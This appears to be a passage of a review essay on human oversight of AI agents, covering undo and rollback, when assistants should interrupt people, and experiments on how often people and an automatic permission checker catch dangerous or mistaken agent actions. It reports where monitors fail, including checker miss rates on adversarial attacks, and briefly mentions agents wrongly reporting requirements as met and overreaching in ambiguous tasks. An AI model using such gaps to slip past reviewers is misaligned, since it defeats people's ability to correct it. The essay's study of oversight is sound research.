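In a live conversation, an action that was right when the assistant took it may be wrong a minute later. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies agents whose users change their instructions halfway through a task. Its method looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and that the agent can't exactly reverse. The agent goes back to the point just before that action, reverses or compensates for what followed, and replans from there.

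They compared this with other responses in simulated tasks such as planning an event. They ran each method 144 times, and an AI model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Add it and carry on, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
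| Know it from the beginning | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as starting again and threw away far less work. It didn't save computing, because it processed somewhat more text than a restart. The tools were simulated, so every compensating action was available whenever the agent needed it, which would not be true of a real printer.

Zhai and colleagues also argue that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it usefully implies that if two steps can happen in either order, the assistant should do the reversible one first. For example, it could draft the new brochure text before it contacts the printer, in case the customer changes the date again.

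*POLAR* (2026) works out the steps an agent could take to reverse a proposed action and shows them before anyone approves it. It contrasts this with STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, in which a separate undo agent keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them if a repair makes things worse. A manager using POLAR's approach could learn, before approving an email, that the only way to correct a mistake in it would be to send another.

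*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer included a way to reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment.

### Can undo replace prior approval?

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and having people check afterwards. They argued that a person can often judge a result more easily than the code that would produce it. A manager can see that a plan gives the wrong date, but might not understand the command that would change it. Their software, GoEx, was meant to make actions reversible where possible, for example by saving a copy of an email before deleting it. For actions that can't be undone, they proposed "damage confinement", which limits what the agent can do. A user might let an agent read email but not send it,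 or accept the risk of a misdelivered pizza but not give the agent access to a bank account.

So even this proposal didn't rely on undo alone. How many approval requests undo can replace depends on the work. YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's requests on file tasks, where nearly everything can be staged. Undo helped much less when Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to records of agents doing more varied tasks, some of which involved outside services. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, their policy would have asked for approval 1,904 times, slightly more than a simple rule that separated reading from writing. Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed only one of those requests. The simulation allowed this only for additions to certain private files, so better tools might remove more requests, but copying files can't undo messages sent to other people.

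Undo also requires someone to discover the mistake while it is still easy to reverse. Among users in Zhong and colleagues' reports whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately. That figure is probably too high, because people can't report damage they haven't found. Meanwhile, people build other work on the mistake. If the manager takes a week to spot the wrong date in the plan, colleagues may already have arranged travel and booked a room for that date, and correcting the plan won't change those bookings.

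People may also take more risks when they trust undo. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi made this argument about Microsoft Word 5.1, in which undo usually worked but stopped working when the user switched to or from the outline view. A user who has learned to experiment freely will sometimes make an irreversible mistake that a more cautious user would have avoided. The next version, Word 6, allowed up to 100 steps of undo, but a user who went back too far and then touched the space bar before choosing "redo" lost all the undone work. An instruction such as "undo everything you did today" carries a similar risk, so the assistant should show what it would remove and keep a way to restore it.

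An action's effects in outside systems are easy to miss. An assistant can move a calendar entry back, but the calendar may email every guest about both changes. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action that sends such notices by whether the change itself is recoverable, and they acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer rules. An assistant that uses their classes could therefore treat a calendar change as safe to make without asking, even if a dozen people receive the wrong time.

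Finally, a backup protects the owner only if the agent can't damage it. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite this folder. An assistant that acts through the manager's own account may also be able to empty the bin or delete old versions. It is safer to keep the copies where the agent has no permission to change them, as YoloFS does. The system must also confirm that a copy exists before the agent acts. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, when the software could not save a copy, it treated the edit as irreversible and held it back.

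## Experiments on when to interrupt a person

People can undo a mistake only after they learn of it, and often only the assistant can tell them in time, which means interrupting them. Psychologists have studied interruption since the 1920s, and their experiments have measured the harm that Horvitz assumed in his calculation.

McFarlane and Latorella (2002) argue in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human-Computer Interaction Design* that computers sometimes have to interrupt busy people. People need to concentrate to make good decisions, but many jobs also depend on noticing sudden changes and supervising automatic systems.

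### Four ways for a machine to interrupt

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) gives the example of an operator who steers an uncrewed aircraft while eight software agents look for events that could affect its mission. The table shows four ways the agents could reach the operator, with a similar design for an AI assistant.

| Method | What happens when an agent finds something | Similar design in an assistant |
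|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The operator has to stop steering and deal with it at once | An approval prompt that covers the screen |
| Negotiated | The agent signals that it has something, and the operator decides when or whether to look | A badge on an icon |
| Mediated | The agent tells a go-between, which picks the moment | A voice assistant that waits for a pause |
| Scheduled | The agent waits for a fixed time, such as every 15 minutes | A daily summary |

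McFarlane compared the four methods with 36 people, who played a computer game while a matching task kept interrupting them. Negotiated interruption worked best overall, but immediate interruption was better when small delays in dealing with the interruption mattered. In the earlier dissertation *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, McFarlane concluded from mixed results that each method has trade-offs.

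Oversight often involves this kind of delay, and letting people choose when to respond protects them only if the action waits for their response. Suppose a small badge shows the manager that the assistant will email the printer in ten seconds. The manager can look at it whenever they like, but will probably wait until the customer has finished speaking, and by then the email will have been sent.

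Under mediation, a go-between handles the interruptions, but McFarlane notes that someone must then supervise the go-between. A continuous assistant is its own go-between, since it both notices problems and decides when to mention them. When it is silent, the manager can't tell whether all is well or the assistant is waiting for a better moment.

### Getting back to the task

Resumption lag is the time a person needs to get back into a task after an interruption. The psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton explained it in 2002 with a theory of how people remember goals. A goal becomes harder to recall while the person attends to something else. The person can return to it faster if they rehearse it before switching or see a reminder on the screen afterwards.

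In 2003, Altmann, Trafton and two colleagues tested whether advance notice of an interruption helps people return to their task. They alerted one group eight seconds before each interruption and gave another group no notice. The people with notice prepared more and resumed their task sooner. With practice, the group without notice also got faster, so people can partly adapt to abrupt interruptions. Later experiments with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people plan how to move disks, also found that a short chance to prepare helped. The benefit of notice is therefore one of the better-replicated results in this field.

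Some people never resume an interrupted task. McFarlane describes a Northwest Airlines crew working through their checklist in Detroit when a controller called with new taxi instructions and a warning about possible wind shear. After the call, the crew did not return to the checklist. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position, mistook the resulting trouble for wind shear, and crashed.

The controller had good reason to call, but even a justified warning can make a person abandon another check. An assistant that interrupts should therefore also help the person find their place again. For example, if a prompt appears while a manager is proofreading a contract, the software could mark the clause they had reached.

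### Breakpoints

A breakpoint is a moment between two parts of a task, when an interruption disrupts the person less. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether they could predict such moments. They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where each step began. Agreement ranged from 60 to 80%. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would lie between steps that most viewers recognised, and the worst in the middle of steps that few agreed on.

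Another 16 people then corrected documents, summarised video clips and searched the web for publications. An experimenter watched their screens remotely and sent a full-screen pop-up at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all. The pop-up showed the first paragraph of a news story, and the person had to choose a headline for it.

People rated their annoyance 56% lower when interrupted at the best moment than at the worst, and 43% lower than at a random one. They also reported less frustration and time pressure, and found the software more respectful of their work. Timing did not significantly affect how mentally demanding they found the task or how well they thought they had done.

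The news quiz was unrelated to the participants' work, and nothing bad happened if it came late. In the video task, the worst moment to interrupt was during the clip, and the best was after the person had written a summary but before they saved it. The clips lasted about 1 minute 45 seconds, so a message that was ready when the clip started would have had to wait that long, and then for the person to write a paragraph. That delay is fine for a news quiz but much too long for a warning about an email that is about to go out.

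Bailey and Konstan (2006) compared interruptions between tasks with interruptions during them, using six kinds of task, including adding, counting and reading. When the interruption came during a task, people took 3 to 27% longer to finish it and made about twice as many errors. In 2008, Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey built software that detected breakpoints in people's work and held notifications until the next breakpoint. People were less frustrated, and reacted to the notifications faster, than when the notifications appeared immediately. The software detected breakpoints reasonably well but had trouble telling major breakpoints from minor ones.

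Breakpoints have therefore shown an advantage in three experiments with different tasks, although Bailey took part in all three. In *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, a separate team, Powers and Scerbo (2023), used a formal breakdown of a task to identify large and small boundaries at which to interrupt. In the dissertation on which that work is based, Powers (2019) notes that interruptions have helped in some experiments and done harm in others, partly because of their timing.

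Studies disagree about how interruptions affect speed. In 2008, Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke had 48 people do office work by email, with or without interruptions. People who were interrupted finished sooner, with no loss of quality, apparently because they worked faster to make up for lost time. But they also reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Bailey and Konstan had found that interruptions slowed people down. The type of task may explain some of the difference, since McFarlane cites earlier research in which interruptions improved performance on simple tasks and reduced it on complex ones. McFarlane's ranking of the four methods comes from a single experiment with one game.

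Simulated users can't settle these disagreements. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, used language models to simulate the participants in ten earlier studies of assistants, and report that the simulations reproduced the main conclusions. Simulations could help researchers try out a design without recruiting participants. But the original results may have been in the models' training data, and an interruption doesn't make a model lose its place in a checklist as it can a pilot.

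### Assistants that offer help unasked

The laboratory pop-ups used no information about the task. An assistant built on a language model can read the person's work and offer relevant help, so its interruptions may be more useful. *Need Help?* (Valerie Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a programming assistant that used the code and the chat history to make suggestions without being asked. Programmers got more done with it and had a better experience.

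*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), by Kevin Pu and colleagues, tested three versions of a programming assistant on eighteen programmers. One only answered requests, another also started conversations, and the third did both and showed where it was working and what it was doing. The two that started conversations made people more efficient but also disrupted their work. Showing the assistant's activity reduced the disruption and made people more aware of what it was doing. That awareness is more relevant to oversight than efficiency is, but the researchers also saw trade-offs in users' control and their understanding of the code.

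*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared help on demand with help after a period of inactivity. The 66 participants played sliding puzzles in which the player moves cars out of the way to free a red one. One group could press a button for help. A second chose in advance how many idle seconds the AI would wait before stepping in and how many moves it would then make. A third got no help. Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent a second and by five cents for every move the AI made. Participants received their average remaining budget as a bonus.

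Both groups with help wasted fewer moves than the group that worked alone, but got no further with the puzzles. The timer group also had significantly less money left than the group that worked alone. The button and timer groups performed about equally well.

The evidence that people like the timer better is weak. The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7 and the button group rated it 4.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant only when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help, or for how far they had got. Those adjustments are hard to interpret because the way people received help could have affected both.

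The experiment does provide some evidence that inactivity is a sign of being stuck. Before pressing the button, people typically paused for longer than about 92% of the gaps between their other actions. This sign would be less reliable in the project manager's meeting, because a manager who has stopped typing may be listening closely to the customer, which makes it a bad moment to offer help. Inactivity also doesn't indicate whether the assistant is about to make a mistake.

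### Short waits while an agent works

The 2026 experiment closest to oversight, *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues), studies the minute or two that people spend waiting for an agent. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched the agent for errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped an agent after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the record of an agent's reasoning hard to follow, and one said they missed the end of a run "all the time" even while watching for it.

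The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat next to the agent's own. It lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified, along with ideas the user might want to explore. Sidecar can't change the agent's work. Its suggestions appear in small text instead of pop-ups, and it adds no new ones while the user is typing to the agent. An earlier version showed whole cards that appeared and disappeared, but the researchers dropped it because it grabbed too much attention.

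Sixteen people at a technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without it. Half made videos and half built small web applications. The table covers the 119 waits and the participants' median ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
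| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Feeling that their attention was fragmented | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants said they discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One realised which game the agent was building early enough to step in. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished interface.

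This is evidence that well-timed information can give people more control. It doesn't show how much more, because Pu and colleagues did not plant errors and count how many the participants caught. Participants worked harder with Sidecar, and some found it tiring when suggestions looked too far ahead or came in quick succession. One said it was like deciding small and big things at the same time. Participants were also free to attend to Sidecar because they were waiting, while the manager in the meeting has a customer to talk to.

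### PITCH: the right moment in a group chat

Some researchers have tested whether language models can find a good moment to interrupt. PITCH, a benchmark published in October 2026, covers group conversations. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four. The groups discussed research or planned trips and events. Afterwards, participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a bus fare. Each group member then marked the best place in the conversation for a message and the range of acceptable places, or said that it should not appear at all.

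The participants who placed a message all chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages, but 77% of messages had at least one turn that everyone accepted. After seeing one another's choices, participants kept 85% of the ideal turns they reconsidered. Some disagreement came from messages that would have been useful twice. For example, a suggestion about snacks fitted when food first came up and again when the group returned to it much later. Because participants often preferred different turns, an assistant in a group can't satisfy everyone just by learning one person's preferences.

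Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations. In the realistic version of the test, a model saw one turn at a time, decided whether to post the message, and could not take it back. In an easier version, it could look five turns ahead. In the easiest, it read the whole conversation before choosing.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's ideal turn | Within someone's acceptable range |
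|---|---|---|
| Models, one turn at a time | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, with the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, one turn at a time | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The models' scores are averages. The best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched an ideal turn 32.8% of the time when it worked turn by turn, more often than the outside readers did. The worst scored 6.2%.

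Nearly all the badly timed messages came too early. Working turn by turn, the models posted 46.4% of messages before anyone's acceptable range began and only 1.0% after every range had ended. The outside readers were also too early 39.7% of the time. When the models explained a decision to speak, they argued in 93% of cases that the message was relevant, but considered waiting in only 0.14%.

Part of this may come from having to decide repeatedly. If a model has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to speak at each turn, and the right moment is 20 turns away, it will speak too early 64% of the time. A continuous assistant decides far more often. If it processed 9,000 slices of input in a half-hour meeting and wrongly spoke in an average of one slice in 10,000, it would interrupt at least once in about 59% of such meetings, assuming its errors were independent. Designers could reduce the number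 of decisions, for example by letting the assistant consider unprompted remarks only at pauses.

PITCH can't show whether an early message would have done harm, because participants judged it with the whole conversation in front of them, and a real message would have changed what people said next. The messages also only offered information. When an assistant is instead about to act, for example by emailing the printer, speaking a few turns too early is much less serious than speaking one turn too late.

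Models have also done badly when they had to watch as well as listen. In May 2026, *OmniInteract* (Lu, Li and colleagues) tested them on 250 videos containing 1,430 points at which they should respond. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 for both quality and timing, and the best model scored 0.368 overall. On tasks where a single instruction called for several responses over time, such as guiding someone through a procedure or pointing out errors, no model scored above 0.052. "Warn me if anything looks wrong" is an instruction of this kind.

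### DuplexAct: speaking up at once

A person who describes something dangerous needs a warning before they finish the sentence. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) included 200 such cases in a test of full-duplex speech models. In each case, a synthetic voice described a danger at home or in a car, such as typing an address into the satnav while driving. To pass the first stage, the model had to start speaking at least one second before the voice stopped. Another model then judged whether the tested model had identified the danger and either explained it or said what to do instead.

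| Model | Spoke up in time, out of 200 | Of those, gave a proper warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 | – |
| Grok Voice | 0 | – |
| Moshi (open source) | 92 | 0 |

Moshi's 92 interruptions seem to have come from simply talking over people rather than from vigilance. It also interrupted in 178 of 200 cases where the person needed some other kind of help, and it never gave that help. GPT-Realtime's safety interruptions typically began about two seconds before the point the researchers had marked as the right one, so many of them were probably not reactions to the danger.

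Dong and colleagues tested the commercial models in September. Their tests did not include GPT-Live or the Thinking Machines model, so the newest full-duplex systems may do better. But a designer can't assume that an assistant will raise the alarm just because it can listen and speak at the same time.

The commercial models were much better at stopping. All four fell silent every time a user interrupted, after a median of 1.6 to 2.4 seconds. This stops only the speech, not a task that a background model is doing.

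They had more trouble when the user turned to say something to another person in the middle of a request. GPT-Realtime stayed silent during 95% of these asides, but only 54% of its later answers were unaffected by them. For the other three commercial models, the share of unaffected answers ranged from 43 to 61%. Good timing can therefore hide a misunderstanding. For example, an assistant may stay silent while the manager discusses a possible date with a colleague, then treat what the manager said as an instruction.

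### Separate timing rules for warnings and offers

The laboratory results favour waiting for a breakpoint, such as the gap between two tasks, before interrupting someone. But when that person is overseeing an assistant, the breakpoint may come after the last chance to stop an action. Most of these experiments would not reveal this problem because they measured annoyance, workload, speed or agreement about the best moment to interrupt. A warning that arrived between two tasks could score very well on those measures even if it came just after the damage. To measure control, researchers would have to let an assistant announce actions with real deadlines, make some of the actions wrong, vary the timing of the announcements, and count how many wrong actions people stopped.

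Until someone does this, designers can at least work out when each kind of message stops being useful. An offer of help usually loses its value slowly, so the assistant should wait for a breakpoint and drop the offer if it goes out of date first. If the assistant has found a cheaper venue for the product launch, for example, the manager can hear about it after the call.

A warning about the assistant's own action has a deadline. Suppose the assistant will hold the email to the printer for 60 seconds, and the manager needs 20 seconds to notice the warning, understand it and cancel, so the warning must come within the first 40 seconds. If breakpoints come at random, once a minute on average, the chance of one in that time is 49%. Otherwise, the assistant has to interrupt the manager mid-sentence or let the email go out unchecked.

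If the assistant holds the email for five minutes instead, it has 280 seconds to give the warning, and the chance of a breakpoint rises to 99%. When an action can wait, delaying it removes most of the conflict between protecting the manager's attention and giving them control. In 2005, Horvitz and two colleagues proposed a related rule for ordinary notifications, called "bounded deferral", in which the software waits for the person to be free, but only up to a time limit. For a warning, that limit must leave the person enough time to respond before the action's deadline.

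The table extends this reasoning to other messages. No experiment has tested these rules as a set.

| Message | Latest useful moment | If the person stays busy |
|---|---|---|
| An offer of help | When the help goes out of date | Drop it or put it in a summary |
| A question about an action the assistant can hold | When the delay starts to do harm | Keep holding the action |
| A warning about an action that will go ahead | The action's deadline, minus the time the person needs | Interrupt before that moment |
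| A warning about harm already under way | As soon as possible | Interrupt at once, and pause whatever the assistant controls |

In the last case, pausing comes first because it takes none of the person's attention. An agent that can stop deleting emails by itself can ask the person about it a little later instead of warning them immediately. But an assistant can't pause a driver who is reaching for the satnav, so it has to speak immediately.

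The assistant also has to recognise which kind of message it has for the person. In the meeting, it has classified the date as settled by the customer, so it could easily treat the email to the printer as routine news for the end of the call. Choosing the timing rule by what the action does would be safer than choosing it by the model's confidence. The assistant could then be required to notify the person before it sends any message outside the company, even when it detects no problem.

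## Experiments on whether people catch a wrong action

If the assistant is about to email the printer by mistake, notifying the manager helps only if the manager recognises the mistake. Researchers have measured how often people catch an agent's errors, using errors planted in its work or ones it made itself. Participants mostly checked code or web searches at a keyboard, so the results apply less directly to someone in the middle of a conversation.

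### Dangerous commands in approval prompts

The largest of these experiments compared people with auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which an automatic checker replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The automatic checker judged the same commands.

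Anthropic published the totals and the two counts of disagreement. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about one dangerous command in seven. That is higher than the roughly 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary use, so some testers probably recognised the danger, but most did not.

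Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same. Habituation would explain the drop, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. The reviewer in Turan's model of tiring catches everything at first and never less than 20%, whereas these testers were below 20% even early in a session.

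The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have read less carefully than someone whose own database was at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual, so the bias could go either way. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the test used clearly dangerous commands, which suited a checker designed to look for destructive ones. Its account of the study doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers or the checker blocked, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

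The study never had a person and the checker work together, and the result would depend heavily on how they divided the work. If a person also reviewed everything the checker allowed, and judged it as the testers did, they would catch 6 of its 116 misses. The joint catch rate would then be 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone. If the person instead had the final say on everything the checker blocked, they would let through 800 of the 937 commands it was right to block, and the joint rate would fall to 13.0%. People would probably look more closely at a command the checker had just flagged, but no tester saw such a warning. This matters in practice because Claude sometimes asks the user for permission after a block.

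The testers caught 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so commands that were hard for the checker to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

The checker's 89% figure applies to obvious danger. Apollo Research tested it on synthetic attacks designed to get past it, and it missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from April 2026, found that the checker missed most overreaching actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks.

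The email to the printer is closer to the ambiguous kind, because nothing in its wording is dangerous. The manager heard the customer's tone and knows how firm the date was, so a person might do better than a checker. Anthropic's study did not test errors that depended on this kind of private knowledge.

### Checks that miss the error

Approving a prompt takes a second or two. With more time and better tools, people catch more errors but still miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed a basic check that everyone had to run. In the other two, it passed the check but contained a silent defect, an error that participants could find only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running tests of their own. The instructions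 warned participants that passing the basic check did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The table shows how far they got with each defect.

| Stage reached | Defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked something that the task's requirements made relevant | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
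| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two in different ways. Nearly everyone checked something, but the largest loss came from checking the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code for a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily reveal this error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The manager could also check the wrong things by verifying the printer's address and the spelling of the email without asking whether the customer had agreed to the date.

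Participants were usually confident even when they left the defect in place, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Skilled programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but people who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. The share of defects fixed also varied by defect, from 8% for the hardest to 75% for the easiest.

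Feedback seemed to help. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success rate rose from 10 out of 36 to 18 out of 35. They did not check more often in the second half, but more of their checks were relevant. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the effect fades.

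If people check the wrong things, a better record of the agent's work might direct them to the right ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft web agent that shows its plan and asks before taking irreversible actions. Its trace, the record of what it did and why, consists of text and screenshots.

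In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan or take over the browser. The final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none reached the right answer.

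People found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct.

| Display | What it showed | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
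| Citation | A written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. But participants' explanations were consistent with the difference, because those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart made the process easy to follow and hid mistakes within the steps.

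The final interface combined the checklist and assumptions with the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A *g* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

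| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correctly identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Judging from the averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the correct answers, two of which people rejected with the ordinary trace. Participants therefore caught no more errors with the new interface, and they were more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, even the time saving is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

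The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick. An approval prompt that told the manager "Date confirmed by customer ✓" would have the same weakness. Showing the customer's words, "So, the fourteenth, then", would let the manager judge whether the customer had confirmed the date, although nobody has tested that design.

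### Watching an agent while it works

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to judge agents' actions during execution because reviewing outputs can't reliably catch errors. A few results support this. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the twelve participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right time.

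Relying on someone to be watching at the right time is risky. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 22 people supervised Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on pages with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users into choices such as sharing data or buying extras. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent on eight others. They supervised by watching recordings of the agent, which they could pause, and they could skip the rest of a task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

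People supervising the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 dark patterns, equally often for four and less often for two. (The paper's text gives the number of improvements as 14, but its table shows 10.) The largest gain was on pre-ticked boxes, which 80% avoided with the agent and 33% avoided alone. Operator's own caution may explain part of the improvement, since Tang and colleagues chose it as the most cautious of the agents they had tested. Participants also tended to stop a task as soon as the agent did anything unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This protected them from manipulations they hadn't noticed, but an assistant stopped that readily would get little work done.

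Watching also narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent had selected. One participant said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched between a panel showing the agent's plan and another showing its actions, and often missed quick changes. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. A recording is easier to supervise than a live agent because a viewer can pause it without missing anything.

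People also get worse at spotting events the longer they watch. The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge described comes from experiments in the 1940s, in which Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small, regular steps for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Later researchers called the decline in detection rate over time the vigilance decrement.

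People who supervise automation can also miss failures because they have learned to trust it, which is called automation complacency. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. People missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They caught nearly all of the failures when monitoring the engines was their only task, so complacency seems to depend on having other tasks.

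People can also fail to stop a wrong action that they are watching. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers who faced this, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. Only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. They saw the object and apparently expected the car to deal with it. An agent's "watch mode" could fail in the same way, even if the user never looks away from the screen.

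### Taking back control of a car

Driving experiments also provide the most detailed measurements of how quickly people step in. The usual measure is takeover time, which runs from the moment a warning sounds or a hazard appears until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. The studies' 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026).

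Much of this range reflects how urgent the situation was. Drivers given a 60-second countdown took an average of 19.8 seconds. They probably could have reacted faster but had no reason to. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
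| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take over faster the second time, so many experiments probably overstate how fast people would be in their first real emergency. In 92 of the 129 studies, each driver went through several conditions, so many had practised. An owner who has never used an assistant's stop control will be slower to use it than one who has tried it a few times.

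Average takeover times also hide the minority of drivers who take much longer and are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. They warn that their data can't show how much time would be safe, since an accident may depend on an extreme case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

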